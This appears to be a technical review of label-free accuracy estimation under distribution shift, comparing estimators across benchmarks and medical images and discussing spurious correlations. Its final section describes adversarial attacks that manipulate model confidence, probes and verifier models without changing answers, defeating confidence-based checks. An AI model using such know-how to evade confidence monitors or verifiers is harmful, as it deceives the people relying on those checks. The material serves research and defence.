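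Klivans and colleagues used these techniques to obtain algorithms for linear boundaries, intersections of several linear boundaries, and decision trees. The algorithms make no assumption about the distribution of target inputs, but they require source inputs to follow a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution, and images of tissue do not. If no classifier in the family is perfect on both datasets, the error guarantee must grow in proportion to λ, which can't be measured without target labels.

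Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that, without assumptions about the source distribution, rejecting a whole target dataset is computationally equivalent to the seemingly harder task of rejecting individual inputs. An algorithm that rejects the target data has detected a difference from the source data. Their method runs this algorithm repeatedly to divide the inputs into regions where the algorithm accepts, regions with almost only source inputs, and regions with almost only target inputs. It declines to classify inputs in the last group.

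Earlier work showed that, under standard assumptions, rejecting individual inputs is computationally hard even for linear boundaries. The equivalence extends this hardness to rejecting whole datasets, so efficient algorithms need either a well-behaved source distribution or more information. For linear boundaries, it is enough for the algorithm to be able to request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the target data.

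Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightened the classical guarantee. For a single classifier h, that guarantee can be written as

target error ≤ source error + largest Δ(h, f) + λ

where f ranges over the family. The middle term is the quantity DIS²'s critic tries to maximize, and DIS² in effect replaces λ with its assumption about the true labels. Stavropoulos instead measures

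shift multiaccuracy error = largest value of [ disagreement of h and f on target data − source error of f ]

Measuring the shift multiaccuracy error of a model h requires no target labels. If this error is small, h disagrees with each classifier f on the target data at most slightly more often than f is wrong on the source data. Applying this to the best joint classifier shows that h's target error is at most the shift multiaccuracy error plus λ, the sum of that classifier's source and target errors.

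With suitable training on source data, the shift multiaccuracy error is at most the largest Δ(h, f) plus a small constant, so the separate source error term disappears. If there is no shift and the best classifier in the family has 10% error, λ is 20% and the bound falls from about 30% to about 20%. The new bound may require a classifier that makes some predictions at random, and it still contains λ.

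## How the estimators compare on real shifts

Published comparisons disagree about which estimator is best and even about how good a single estimator is. On newly collected CIFAR-10 images, average thresholded confidence (ATC) has an error of about 3 points in one study and almost 13 in another. The studies differ in which models they test and how they measure success, and both choices affect the ranking.

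### Why comparisons disagree

Some researchers test an estimator with one model on many target datasets, while others use many models on each dataset. Suppose an estimator is accurate for strong models but overestimates the accuracy of weak ones by 10 points. It will look excellent when tested with one strong model on 50 datasets, but its average error will be 5 points when tested with 100 models, half of them weak.

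Estimators can also be judged by either absolute error or correlation. Baek and colleagues compared ALine-D, their agreement-based estimator, with the projection norm, a score based on changes in a network's weights. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D had an R² of 0.974 and the projection norm 0.973. But only ALine-D outputs an accuracy, so Baek and colleagues had to leave the projection norm out of their main comparison.

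Temperature scaling can also change the estimators' ranking. On natural ImageNet shifts, Garg and colleagues found an error of 6.2 points for disagreement between two networks, 8.1 for difference of confidences (DoC) and 18.1 for average confidence (AC). After temperature scaling, DoC's error fell to 5.8 and AC's to 6.0, both below the error for disagreement, which stayed at 6.2.

Some methods, including the regression version of DoC, need labeled shifted datasets for tuning. Garg et al. and Baek et al. assumed that no such datasets were available and tested the simple version of DoC, so we can infer little from their results about the regression version.

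### One network on many target datasets

Garg and colleagues trained one type of network for each source dataset and varied the target data. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, after temperature scaling. The ATC results use negative entropy as the score.

| Target data | AC | DoC | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
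| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 13.1 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Digits from other sources | 14.8 | 14.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

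ATC had the lowest error in every row, and it still would have if the other methods had used temperature scaling and ATC had not. On natural ImageNet shifts, ATC's error was about a seventh of the next best method's, but on cell images and Amazon reviews it was less than a point below AC's.

Temperature scaling reduced ATC's estimation error on natural ImageNet shifts from 2.1 to 0.8 points but raised it on corrupted ImageNet images from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

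On the two text datasets, estimates from disagreement were off by 17 to 18 points, far more than those from any confidence method. Garg and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT for both datasets, and the two copies compared on each probably made many of the same mistakes. Saxena and colleagues later found this problem in lightly fine-tuned copies of other pretrained models.

This design suits ATC because its threshold has to transfer for only one well-trained network at a time. The comparison's four WILDS datasets also did not include the lymph-node images or the camera-trap photographs, on which ATC later did badly.

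### Many networks on each target dataset

Baek and colleagues averaged errors over 50 networks for ImageNetV2 and at least 150 for most other shifts. For each confidence method, they reported whichever result was better, with or without temperature scaling. Making that choice requires target labels, so it gives these older methods a small advantage.

| Target data | ALine-D | ATC | DoC | Disagreement |
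|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, snow | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, changed color saturation | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| Cell images (RxRx1) | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 8.7 |
| Lymph-node images (Camelyon17) | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 6.8 |
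| Camera-trap photographs (iWildCam) | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

On the first eight datasets, where agreement follows a line, ALine-D's average error is 1.5 points and ATC's is 1.9. Almost all of this difference comes from the cell images. On the other seven, the averages are 1.65 and 1.72, so someone with a single network gains little by training dozens more to use ALine-D.

ALine-D's clearest advantage was on the last two datasets, where its error was about 5 points and ATC's was about 12. These are also the datasets without an agreement line, so users who followed the method's own check would reject the estimate. Baek and colleagues could not explain why ALine-D did relatively well there. AC did better on the camera-trap photographs, with an error of 4.5 points.

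Testing many networks favors ALine-D, which uses information from all of them to estimate the accuracy of each. ATC uses only the network under test, and Baek and colleagues found that its estimates were worst for networks with low target accuracy. ATC would look better in a comparison with fewer such networks.

### Confidence, class spread and their combination

Deng and colleagues compared 12 scores in 2025. Some measure only confidence, some measure only how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes, and some combine the two, such as the nuclear norm and confidence optimal transport (COT). They first tested each network separately on many versions of ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. Averaged over 16 pairings of a network with a dataset family, R² was 0.89 for ATC, about 0.93 for the best score that uses only class spread, and 0.98 for the nuclear norm.

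A few networks account for much of ATC's lower average. On corrupted ImageNet images, ATC's R² was 0.41 for ConvNeXt and between 0.96 and 0.98 for the other four networks. The nuclear norm's R² for ConvNeXt was 0.97. On corruptions that take a scene's depth and geometry into account, ATC had the higher average, 0.985 against 0.975. The combined scores are therefore safer when nobody knows how a network's confidence behaves, but they are not always better.

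The networks included two versions of CLIP that were not trained on ImageNet labels. The confidence scores worked about as well for these as for ordinary networks. On corrupted ImageNet images, ATC had an R² of 0.96 for one version and 0.98 for the other, while the nuclear norm had 0.99 and 0.96.

The benchmarks favor scores that reward an even spread of predictions across classes. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have the same number of images in each class, and corrupting the images doesn't change that. Deng and colleagues therefore built unbalanced versions of the corrupted ImageNet sets. AC and DoC continued to track accuracy at every level of imbalance, while the scores based on spread alone did poorly throughout. The combined scores became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one, and many medical datasets are much less balanced than that.

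The same study ranked many models on one dataset. For ImageNet, it used 180 ordinary networks and 90 vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The table gives rank correlations with true performance for several target datasets.

| Target data | AC | ATC | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, heavy noise | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
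| Lymph-node images | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Camera-trap photographs | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

ATC's threshold depends on source accuracy, which by itself predicts target accuracy very well on newly collected test sets, so ATC's near-perfect rankings in the first two rows are less impressive than they look. AC, which does not use source accuracy, ranked the models less well. ATC's advantage disappeared on noisy CIFAR-10 images and lymph-node images, where source accuracy is a poor guide to target accuracy.

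On the camera-trap photographs, ATC ranked models fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84. But Baek and colleagues used a different set of networks and found that ATC's estimates were off by 12 points.

### Medical images and separate corrections for each class

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, from October 2026, tested estimators on unbalanced data and for measures other than accuracy. Its method, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each predicted class and averages three estimators. The tasks were classifying skin lesions, classifying images from unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and outlining the heart, the prostate and brain lesions in MRI scans. Outlining, or segmentation, means classifying every pixel. The paper scores it with F1, which here measures how much the predicted and true regions overlap.

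The paper counts 6,572 test settings, but many repeat the same shift with a different performance measure, training method or amount of data. Of the 449 distinct shifts, 421 are synthetic and 28 come from other hospitals, scanners or image collections. The table gives average errors in percentage points, for accuracy on skin lesions and for F1 on the other tasks.

| Task and shift | DoC | ATC | ATC, one threshold per class | MOVAL |
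|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 7 other collections | 15.3 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Heart, 4 other sites | 15.5 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Prostate, 5 other sites | 18.8 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions, 83 synthetic shifts | 23.1 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Brain lesions, 12 other scanners | 51.7 | 40.5 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

Separate thresholds reduced ATC's error in every row. This makes sense for segmentation, where most pixels are background and a single threshold mainly reflects how well the model recognizes the background. Separate corrections also changed how the methods ranked. On the heart images from other sites, they reduced DoC's error to 2.4 points, below ATC's 3.6.

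The last two rows show that an estimator's error can be much smaller on synthetic shifts than on real ones. MOVAL's F1 estimates for brain lesions were off by 2.1 points on synthetically altered scans and 25.5 points on scans from other machines. The paper's overall figure of 7.7 points for 3D segmentation averages these two results with the prostate results, and it describes neither brain-lesion result well.

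A method can also estimate accuracy well but other measures poorly. On skin lesions, MOVAL's error was 3.9 points for accuracy but 23.2 for F1 averaged over the classes. Rare classes have little effect on accuracy but count as much as common ones in that average.

Fitting a correction for each class requires enough labeled source examples of that class. On unbalanced CIFAR-10, cutting the labeled source set from 3,000 images to 150 raised MOVAL's error in estimating accuracy from 2.8 to 3.9 points, and its error in estimating F1 from 8.5 to 15.4 points.

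The researchers also chose a different set of three estimators for each task and measure. If target results influenced those choices, MOVAL's errors will be larger on new data. The single-estimator results do not have this problem and already show most of the improvement from separate corrections.

### Which differences survive a change of protocol

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, from June 2026, reran the older estimators on networks with different architectures and random seeds, saved at different stages of training. The table compares ATC's error with DoC's in this rerun and in the two comparisons from 2022. The middle column uses ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, while the others average over several natural shifts for ImageNet.

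| Target data | One type of network (2022) | Many networks (2022) | Several stages of training (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 0.8 vs. 5.8 | 1.1 vs. 11.5 | 1.5 vs. 6.3 |
| Satellite images | 2.7 vs. 4.5 | 1.5 vs. 2.6 | 2.3 vs. 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected | 2.9 vs. 6.1 | 1.2 vs. 3.9 | 12.7 vs. 11.5 |
| Cell images | 4.5 vs. 6.0 | 3.0 vs. 0.8 | not tested |
| Digits from other sources | 3.5 vs. 14.6 | not tested | 13.8 vs. 2.0 |

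ATC beat DoC on ImageNet and satellite images in all three studies. On digits, the order reversed between the 2022 study, which used a fully connected network, and the 2026 study, which used a small convolutional one, so the architecture may be responsible. On CIFAR-10, the rerun included networks from several stages of training, and ATC's threshold may transfer less well for networks that have not finished training. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

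The choice of score affected ATC similarly in 2022 and 2026. In the rerun, negative entropy had an error of 1.5 points on natural ImageNet shifts and 4.1 on corruptions, compared with 2.5 and 2.6 for maximum confidence. A user who can tell which kind of shift to expect can therefore choose the score in advance.

Disagreement between two networks also had a similar error across studies, though it was seldom accurate. Its error on natural ImageNet shifts was between 6.2 and 6.7 points in all three studies, and its error on digits was 24.4 points in 2022 and 25.1 in 2026.

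There is less reason to expect one estimator to be best on text and tabular data. The confidence methods differed by less than a point on Amazon reviews but by about 4 points on online comments. On tabular data, the error of Kivimäki and colleagues' method varied so much across datasets that the choice between two good estimators may matter much less than the dataset.

The lymph-node images most closely match hospital B's problem, and ATC failed on them under both designs that included them. Its estimates were off by 11.9 points on average, and its ranking of 45 models was close to random. ALine-D had the lowest absolute error, at 5.5 points, and the nuclear norm gave the best ranking.

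## Large shifts, new subpopulations and spurious correlations

Label-free estimators are least reliable when accuracy falls furthest. When confidence-based estimators overestimated accuracy in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, they did so by 8 to 12 points on average, and the error grew as true accuracy fell.

An estimator that captures only part of each drop in accuracy would produce this pattern. Suppose a classifier has 90% accuracy at hospital A and an estimator captures 60% of any drop. If the true accuracy at hospital B is 80%, the estimate is 84%, which is 4 points too high. If the true accuracy is 40%, the estimate is 60%, which is 20 points too high. A safety margin of 5 points would cover the mild shift but not the severe one. An estimate far below the source accuracy is therefore a reason to suspect that the true accuracy is even lower.

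### New subpopulations

Garg and colleagues measured this problem on BREEDS by comparing familiar subpopulations with new ones, such as unseen breeds of dog, under the same kinds of corruption and natural shift. The table gives each estimator's mean absolute error in percentage points after temperature scaling, first for familiar subpopulations and then for new ones.

| Task | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
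|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10.9 → 21.6 | 10.5 → 21.2 | 10.7 → 20.6 | 4.2 → 6.6 |
| Entity-30 | 14.3 → 26.3 | 13.5 → 25.4 | 12.9 → 23.2 | 7.6 → 10.6 |
| Living-17 | 10.5 → 26.1 | 10.1 → 25.7 | 9.9 → 23.5 | 4.2 → 11.4 |
| Non-living-26 | 16.1 → 29.9 | 15.6 → 29.3 | 16.6 → 29.6 | 10.3 → 18.3 |

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) had the lowest error in every case, but an error of 18 points can make a classifier with 60% accuracy look like one with 78%. The error probably arises because the network learned features that separate the breeds in its training data. A new breed may resemble the wrong class on those features, so the network makes a confident mistake, which ATC counts as a correct prediction.

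Labeled examples of other shifts helped only partly. On Living-17, Garg and colleagues used labeled, shifted images of familiar subpopulations to fit a regression for the difference of confidences method. This reduced the method's error on new subpopulations from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without using such labels.

### When every model relies on color

A spurious feature can completely hide a drop in accuracy. Suppose hospital A's laboratory uses a dark stain when a doctor suspects cancer and a light stain otherwise. Half of A's images show tumors, and in 90% of its images the color matches the label, with dark for tumors and light for healthy tissue. Hospital B has the same tumor rate but nearly the opposite staining practice, so the color matches the label in only 10% of its images. At both hospitals, the shape of the cell nuclei always indicates the correct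 label.

Color is easier to learn than shape, and the classifier has learned to use nothing else.

| Image | Share at A | Share at B | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, tumor-shaped nuclei | 45% | 5% | Right |
| Light, healthy-shaped nuclei | 45% | 5% | Right |
| Dark, healthy-shaped nuclei | 5% | 45% | Wrong |
| Light, tumor-shaped nuclei | 5% | 45% | Wrong |

The classifier's accuracy is 90% at hospital A and 10% at hospital B. But half the images are dark at each hospital, so its outputs have the same distribution at both. Its confidence stays at about 0.9, varying only slightly with the image's shade, and every confidence-based method estimates 90% accuracy at B. The correction for label shift also gives 90%, because the classifier predicts tumors as often at B as at A.

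Comparing models doesn't help if they all use color. They agree on every image at both hospitals, so treating disagreement as error gives an estimated accuracy of 100%. Because agreement doesn't change between the hospitals, agreement-on-the-line returns the source accuracy of 90%.

In Garg and colleagues' simple model, ATC could follow a changing spurious correlation because the classifier also used the reliable feature and was less confident when the two features conflicted. The classifier here ignores shape, so a conflict doesn't affect its confidence.

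The unlabeled images do contain evidence of the problem, since color and shape conflict in 10% of A's images and 90% of B's. A critic trained for Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound, DIS², can use this conflict. If it predicts from shape, it disagrees with the classifier on 10% of source images and 90% of target images, a discrepancy of 80 points. Before the allowance for sampling error, adding the source error of 10% gives a bound of 90%, which equals the true error. No critic based on color and shape could have a larger discrepancy, because this one disagrees on all the kinds of image that are more common at B and no others.

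However, the critic takes the tested network's internal features as input. If those features carry no information about shape, the critic can use only color, which has the same distribution at both hospitals. The largest possible discrepancy is then zero, and the bound is 10% plus the sampling term, although the true error is 90%. A critic that receives only the network's raw class scores fails in the same way, even if earlier layers still represent shape, because this classifier's scores depend on color alone. The version of DIS² that uses class scores gives tighter bounds, but it is therefore the riskier choice for a developer who suspects a shortcut.

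Whether importance weighting works also depends on its inputs. With weights based on both color and shape, images where the two match get a weight of 1/9 and the others get a weight of 9. The weighted accuracy is 0.9 × 1/9 = 10%, which is correct. Weights based only on the classifier's confidence all equal 1, so the estimated accuracy is 90%.

Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colors correlate with their labels, is a standard experimental version of this example. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that baseline algorithms kept high accuracy when color had its usual relationship to the label but did poorly when the relationship was reversed. Adding training data with the reversed relationship brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy.

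### How source accuracy can become misleading

Real classifiers usually combine reliable and spurious features, and a model that relies more on the spurious ones can be more accurate on source data but less accurate on target data. Suppose a majority group makes up 90% of the source data but only half of the target data, as in Liang and colleagues' experiments. Suppose also that one model is right on 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority, while a second, which relies more on spurious features, is right on 98% and 45%. The second model is then more accurate on the source data (92.7% against 91.5%) but less accurate on the target data (71.5% against 77.5%).

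Liang and colleagues found ranges of models where higher accuracy on the majority group consistently came with lower accuracy on the minority group. To test whether the spurious correlation was the cause, they strengthened it in a training set of 10,000 images while keeping the size of each group and class fixed. The relationship between majority and minority accuracy became more curved.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relationship between source and target accuracy across a collection of models. On Colored MNIST, they trained networks to tell digits below 5 from the rest until the networks fit every training label, including the wrong ones. They then measured target accuracy on data with correct labels and a weaker link between color and label. Models with higher source accuracy also had higher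 target accuracy when there was little label noise, but lower target accuracy when there was more.

The researchers repeated the test with more than 400 networks on satellite images, using a training set in which geographic region was a spurious feature.

| Training labels | Did the networks fit every training label? | Relationship between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | Yes | Positive |
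| Noise with probability 0.5 | Yes | Negative |
| Noise with probability 0.5 | No | Positive, but weaker |

A spurious feature therefore reversed the line in these experiments only when the networks also memorized wrong labels. Early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller networks could prevent this memorization. The noise in the satellite experiment was severe, so the result is better evidence that a reversal can happen than that it is common.

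Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a linear classifier. Correct labels depend on a few signal features, but the classifier needs irrelevant features to memorize the wrong labels. A shift that changes only the irrelevant features can then change its predictions.

For example, suppose the classifier predicts "tumor" for scores above zero and gives a tumor a score of 2. It gives a weight of 0.1 to each of k irrelevant features. The shift changes each of these features independently by a normally distributed amount with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, so the score falls by 0.05k on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1√k. The classifier then has a 7% chance of missing the tumor with 25 such features, 76% with 50 and 99.9% with 100.

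More training data made this worse in their linear experiments. At a fixed noise rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize, and the classifier used more irrelevant features. Source accuracy kept rising while target accuracy fell.

### The dispute over how common reversals are

On many benchmarks, plotting models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on the original data gives nearly a straight line. One explanation is that spurious features seldom do much harm in practice. Critics reply that the choice of models and benchmarks makes the harm hard to see.

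Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, reexamined the lymph-node data. They retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks with ten random seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. They also trained sets of classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. For nearly all the pretrained networks, target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose over at least part of the range.

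Earlier studies could easily have missed these downward trends. The trends disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten pretrained networks on the same chart. The points formed a vertical band, with similar source accuracies and widely varying target accuracies.

Teney and colleagues also found reversals on four of five other datasets, using ordinary training and common variants of it. But on the lymph-node data, source accuracy varied little among the ordinary classifiers, and the trend was clearest among those the researchers had deliberately made different. So reversals do occur on real data, but the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how often they do.

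Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a strong positive line suggests a benchmark does not test for harmful spurious features. They derived conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on such features and showed that a strong positive line should not appear when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined had one. A line on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well when a spurious correlation reverses.

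Source and target accuracy can also follow a clean line over a whole dataset while the trend reverses on some of its examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched for target examples on which models with higher source accuracy did worse. They chose the examples using one set of models and tested for the reversal on others.

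For chest X-rays from an unseen hospital system, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 on all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up 47% of the online comments, 41% of the lymph-node images from one hospital and 27% from another, and 6% of the sketches in PACS. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets. It was near zero on the most frequently misclassified examples, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversals.

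Salaudeen and colleagues used target labels to find these subsets, with a method that looks specifically for reversals. An accuracy estimate for the full dataset can still be right, but a hospital whose patients resemble the reversed subset could choose the wrong model by relying on the overall line. The researchers also mention the opposing view that a correlation is not spurious if it holds across the target data as a whole. That view is reasonable for someone who only needs the average accuracy on similar data, but it helps little if the mix of patients changes.

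Benchmarks designed around spurious features do not settle the dispute either. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best training method on Waterbirds, where backgrounds can mislead a bird classifier, was the second worst on another benchmark, NICO++. An ordinary model's accuracy barely differed between groups on ImageNetBG (a standard deviation of 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds), so that benchmark gives little information about how well a method prevents failures caused by spurious features. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that question-answering datasets also differ greatly in how well they measure a model's resistance to shortcuts.

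### Warning signs with and without target labels

Some checks need only the labeled source data. In the color example, the classifier's overall accuracy is 90%, but sorting A's images by color and label would show that it is right on every image where the two match and wrong on every image where they don't. Developers can also check whether a network has fit every training label in a dataset with known labeling errors, the condition that reversed the line in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments.

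Unlabeled target data can then show whether the risky cases have become more common. Hospital B could train a second model on outlines of the nuclei, without color, and compare its predictions with the classifier's. A rise in disagreement from 10% to 90% would be a clear warning, but someone first has to suspect that the classifier relies on color. People can't design such a check for a feature they don't know about. Salaudeen and colleagues point out, for example, that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have so far been unable to perceive.

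General measures of unfamiliarity are a poor substitute. Salaudeen and colleagues consistently missed the reversals when they selected the target images farthest from the source images in CLIP's feature space. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) found that outlier detectors became much worse as the spurious correlation in the training data grew stronger. In the color example, there is nothing unfamiliar to detect, because every combination of color and shape at B also occurs at A.

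The check for an agreement line would not detect the failure there either, because the models agree equally often at both hospitals. Without target labels, B cannot verify that confidence still matches accuracy, that models with higher source accuracy still have higher target accuracy, or that nuclear shape still indicates the correct label. Even ten labeled images would probably reveal the failure in this example, because the classifier would get about nine of them wrong.

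## Target data chosen by an adversary

Methods for natural shift assume that whatever produces the target data does not respond to the classifier or the estimator. Miller and colleagues' accuracy line requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers, and Rosenfeld and Garg defend their error bound partly by arguing that nobody chose the true labels to defeat the classifier. A spurious correlation that reverses at hospital B does so by accident. An adversary who knows the classifier can choose inputs because the classifier gets them wrong, and one who also knows the estimator can choose inputs that make its estimate wrong.

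An adversary usually uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Image experiments often let the attacker change each color value in a pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which most viewers would overlook. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender would try to raise the model's confidence in applicants who will default.

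### Altering a quarter of the inputs

Suppose a classifier is right on 92% of unaltered images. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy as the share of predictions with confidence above a threshold, also gives 92%. An attacker then alters a random quarter of the images so that the classifier gets all of them wrong, with confidence above the threshold.

true accuracy = 0.75 × 92% + 0.25 × 0% = 69%

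ATC estimate = 0.75 × 92% + 0.25 × 100% = 94%

Accuracy falls by 23 points while the estimate rises by 2. If the rise looks suspicious, the attacker can leave 8% of the altered images below the threshold, which keeps the estimate at 92%.

An attacker can also make a good classifier look bad. If the alterations push confidence below the threshold on a quarter of the images but change no predictions, accuracy stays at 92% and ATC estimates 69%. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) call the two kinds of attack overconfidence and underconfidence attacks, but their experiments covered only overconfidence. An underconfidence attack on a medical system would make doctors spend time rechecking correct predictions.

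Good results on natural or synthetic shifts are little evidence that a method will work on data chosen by an adversary. *Aries* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) estimates accuracy by running a network 50 times with random parts switched off and grouping images by how consistently the runs pick the same class. It assigns each group of target images the accuracy of the matching group of source images, then averages the result with a second estimate based on the share of unanimous predictions. On corrupted images, the estimates were within 2.6 points of the true accuracy. For one network, 99.6% of unanimous predictions on source images were right, so the method would treat an altered image that got the same wrong class in every run as almost certainly correct. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could invalidate their estimates by moving images toward or away from the boundary between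 classes, and consider this a concern for all methods.

### Attacks on confidence that change no predictions

Galil and El-Yaniv showed that an attacker can lower a classifier's confidence in correct predictions and raise it in wrong ones without changing any predicted class. The attack worked on ImageNet classifiers against ordinary confidence, the average confidence of several networks, and two other measures of uncertainty. Under the strongest attack on one network, about 20% of its most confident predictions were wrong. Checking accuracy with labels would not reveal the attack, because accuracy is unchanged. The attack can also alter images less than an ordinary attack does, because it doesn't need to change the predicted class.

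The effect on an accuracy estimate depends on how the attacker changes the confidences. Suppose a classifier is right on 920 of 1,000 images, and its 80 mistakes have the lowest confidences. A hospital sends the 80 least confident predictions to a pathologist, who catches every mistake. An attacker then swaps the confidences of the 80 mistakes with those of 80 correct predictions. ATC still correctly estimates 92% accuracy. But the pathologist now reviews 80 correct predictions, and the classifier is right on only 840 of the other 920, or 91.3%, slightly below its accuracy on all the images. An estimate of overall accuracy can therefore be correct even when confidence has become useless for deciding which predictions to trust.

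To do this, the attacker must know which predictions are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv call this requirement a weakness of their method for large-scale attacks. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues showed in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (August 2026) that an attacker does not need this knowledge. They attacked four models that answer questions about images, using three sets of questions and seven measures of the model's confidence. Some measures used the probabilities of the words in the answer, and others used probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. The attack could alter only the image and had to leave the model's answer unchanged.

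The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Without an attack, the median AUROC over the seven readings ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 across the 12 combinations of model and question set. When the attacker knew which answers were correct, the median was 0.09 or lower in every combination.

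The attacker without labels used the model's own confidence to guess which answers were correct, then lowered high confidences and raised low ones. AUROC fell to between 0.29 and 0.44, below chance in all 12 combinations. This works because the original confidence was informative. Completely reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.8 gives an AUROC of 0.2 and requires no labels. The researchers tested this version on only two of the seven readings, those with separate data for calibrating the attack.

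They also simulated a system that accepts an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, set so that 10% of wrong answers get through. In the worst case, the attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. When the attack targeted this system directly, the accepted answers were less accurate than the full set of answers in all 12 combinations, after adjusting for how often each model is normally wrong.

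Training the probes to resist the attack made them less informative. For one model, the lightest version of this training gave an AUROC of 0.865 without an attack and 0.061 with one. The most resistant version scored 0.629 and 0.385. However, the attack required full access to the model and a separate calculation for each image, and heavy JPEG compression removed between a quarter and two thirds of the range over which it could move confidence. When answers were long, the probes for two of the four models stayed above chance under attack.

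These experiments measured rankings, not accuracy estimates. But an attacker who can change a model's confidence this much without changing any of its answers should also be able to change the average confidence, or the share of answers with confidence above a threshold.

### When a second model exposes the attack

A second model helps if the alterations do not transfer, meaning that they fool the tested classifier but not the other model. Suppose that in the example with a quarter of the images altered, hospital B also runs a second two-class model with 92% accuracy, and the two models agree on 92% of the unaltered images. If the alterations have no effect on the second model, it is right on 92% of the altered images and agrees with the classifier on only the other 8%. Agreement over all the images is

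0.75 × 92% + 0.25 × 8% = 71%

which is close to the true accuracy of 69%. If the alterations transfer completely, both models make the same mistakes, agreement is 94%, and the second model reveals nothing. If they transfer for half of the altered images, agreement is 82.5%, which shows that something is wrong but misses about half of the problem.

Whether alterations transfer depends partly on what the attacker knows. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a separately trained model, the verifier, to judge whether each answer was right. The table gives the verifier's average AUROC over 12 pairs of models.

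| Attacker's access to the verifier | Verifier's AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None (the attack targets only the answering model) | 0.571 |
| Can see its yes-or-no decisions | 0.601 |
| Can see its scores | 0.480 |
| Full access | 0.287 |

The verifier's AUROC was only 0.655 even without an attack, which is not much better than a random ranking. An attacker without access to the verifier reduced its AUROC only modestly, while the answering model's own confidence had an AUROC of about 0.05 on the same images. Against an attacker with full access, the verifier also did far worse than chance.

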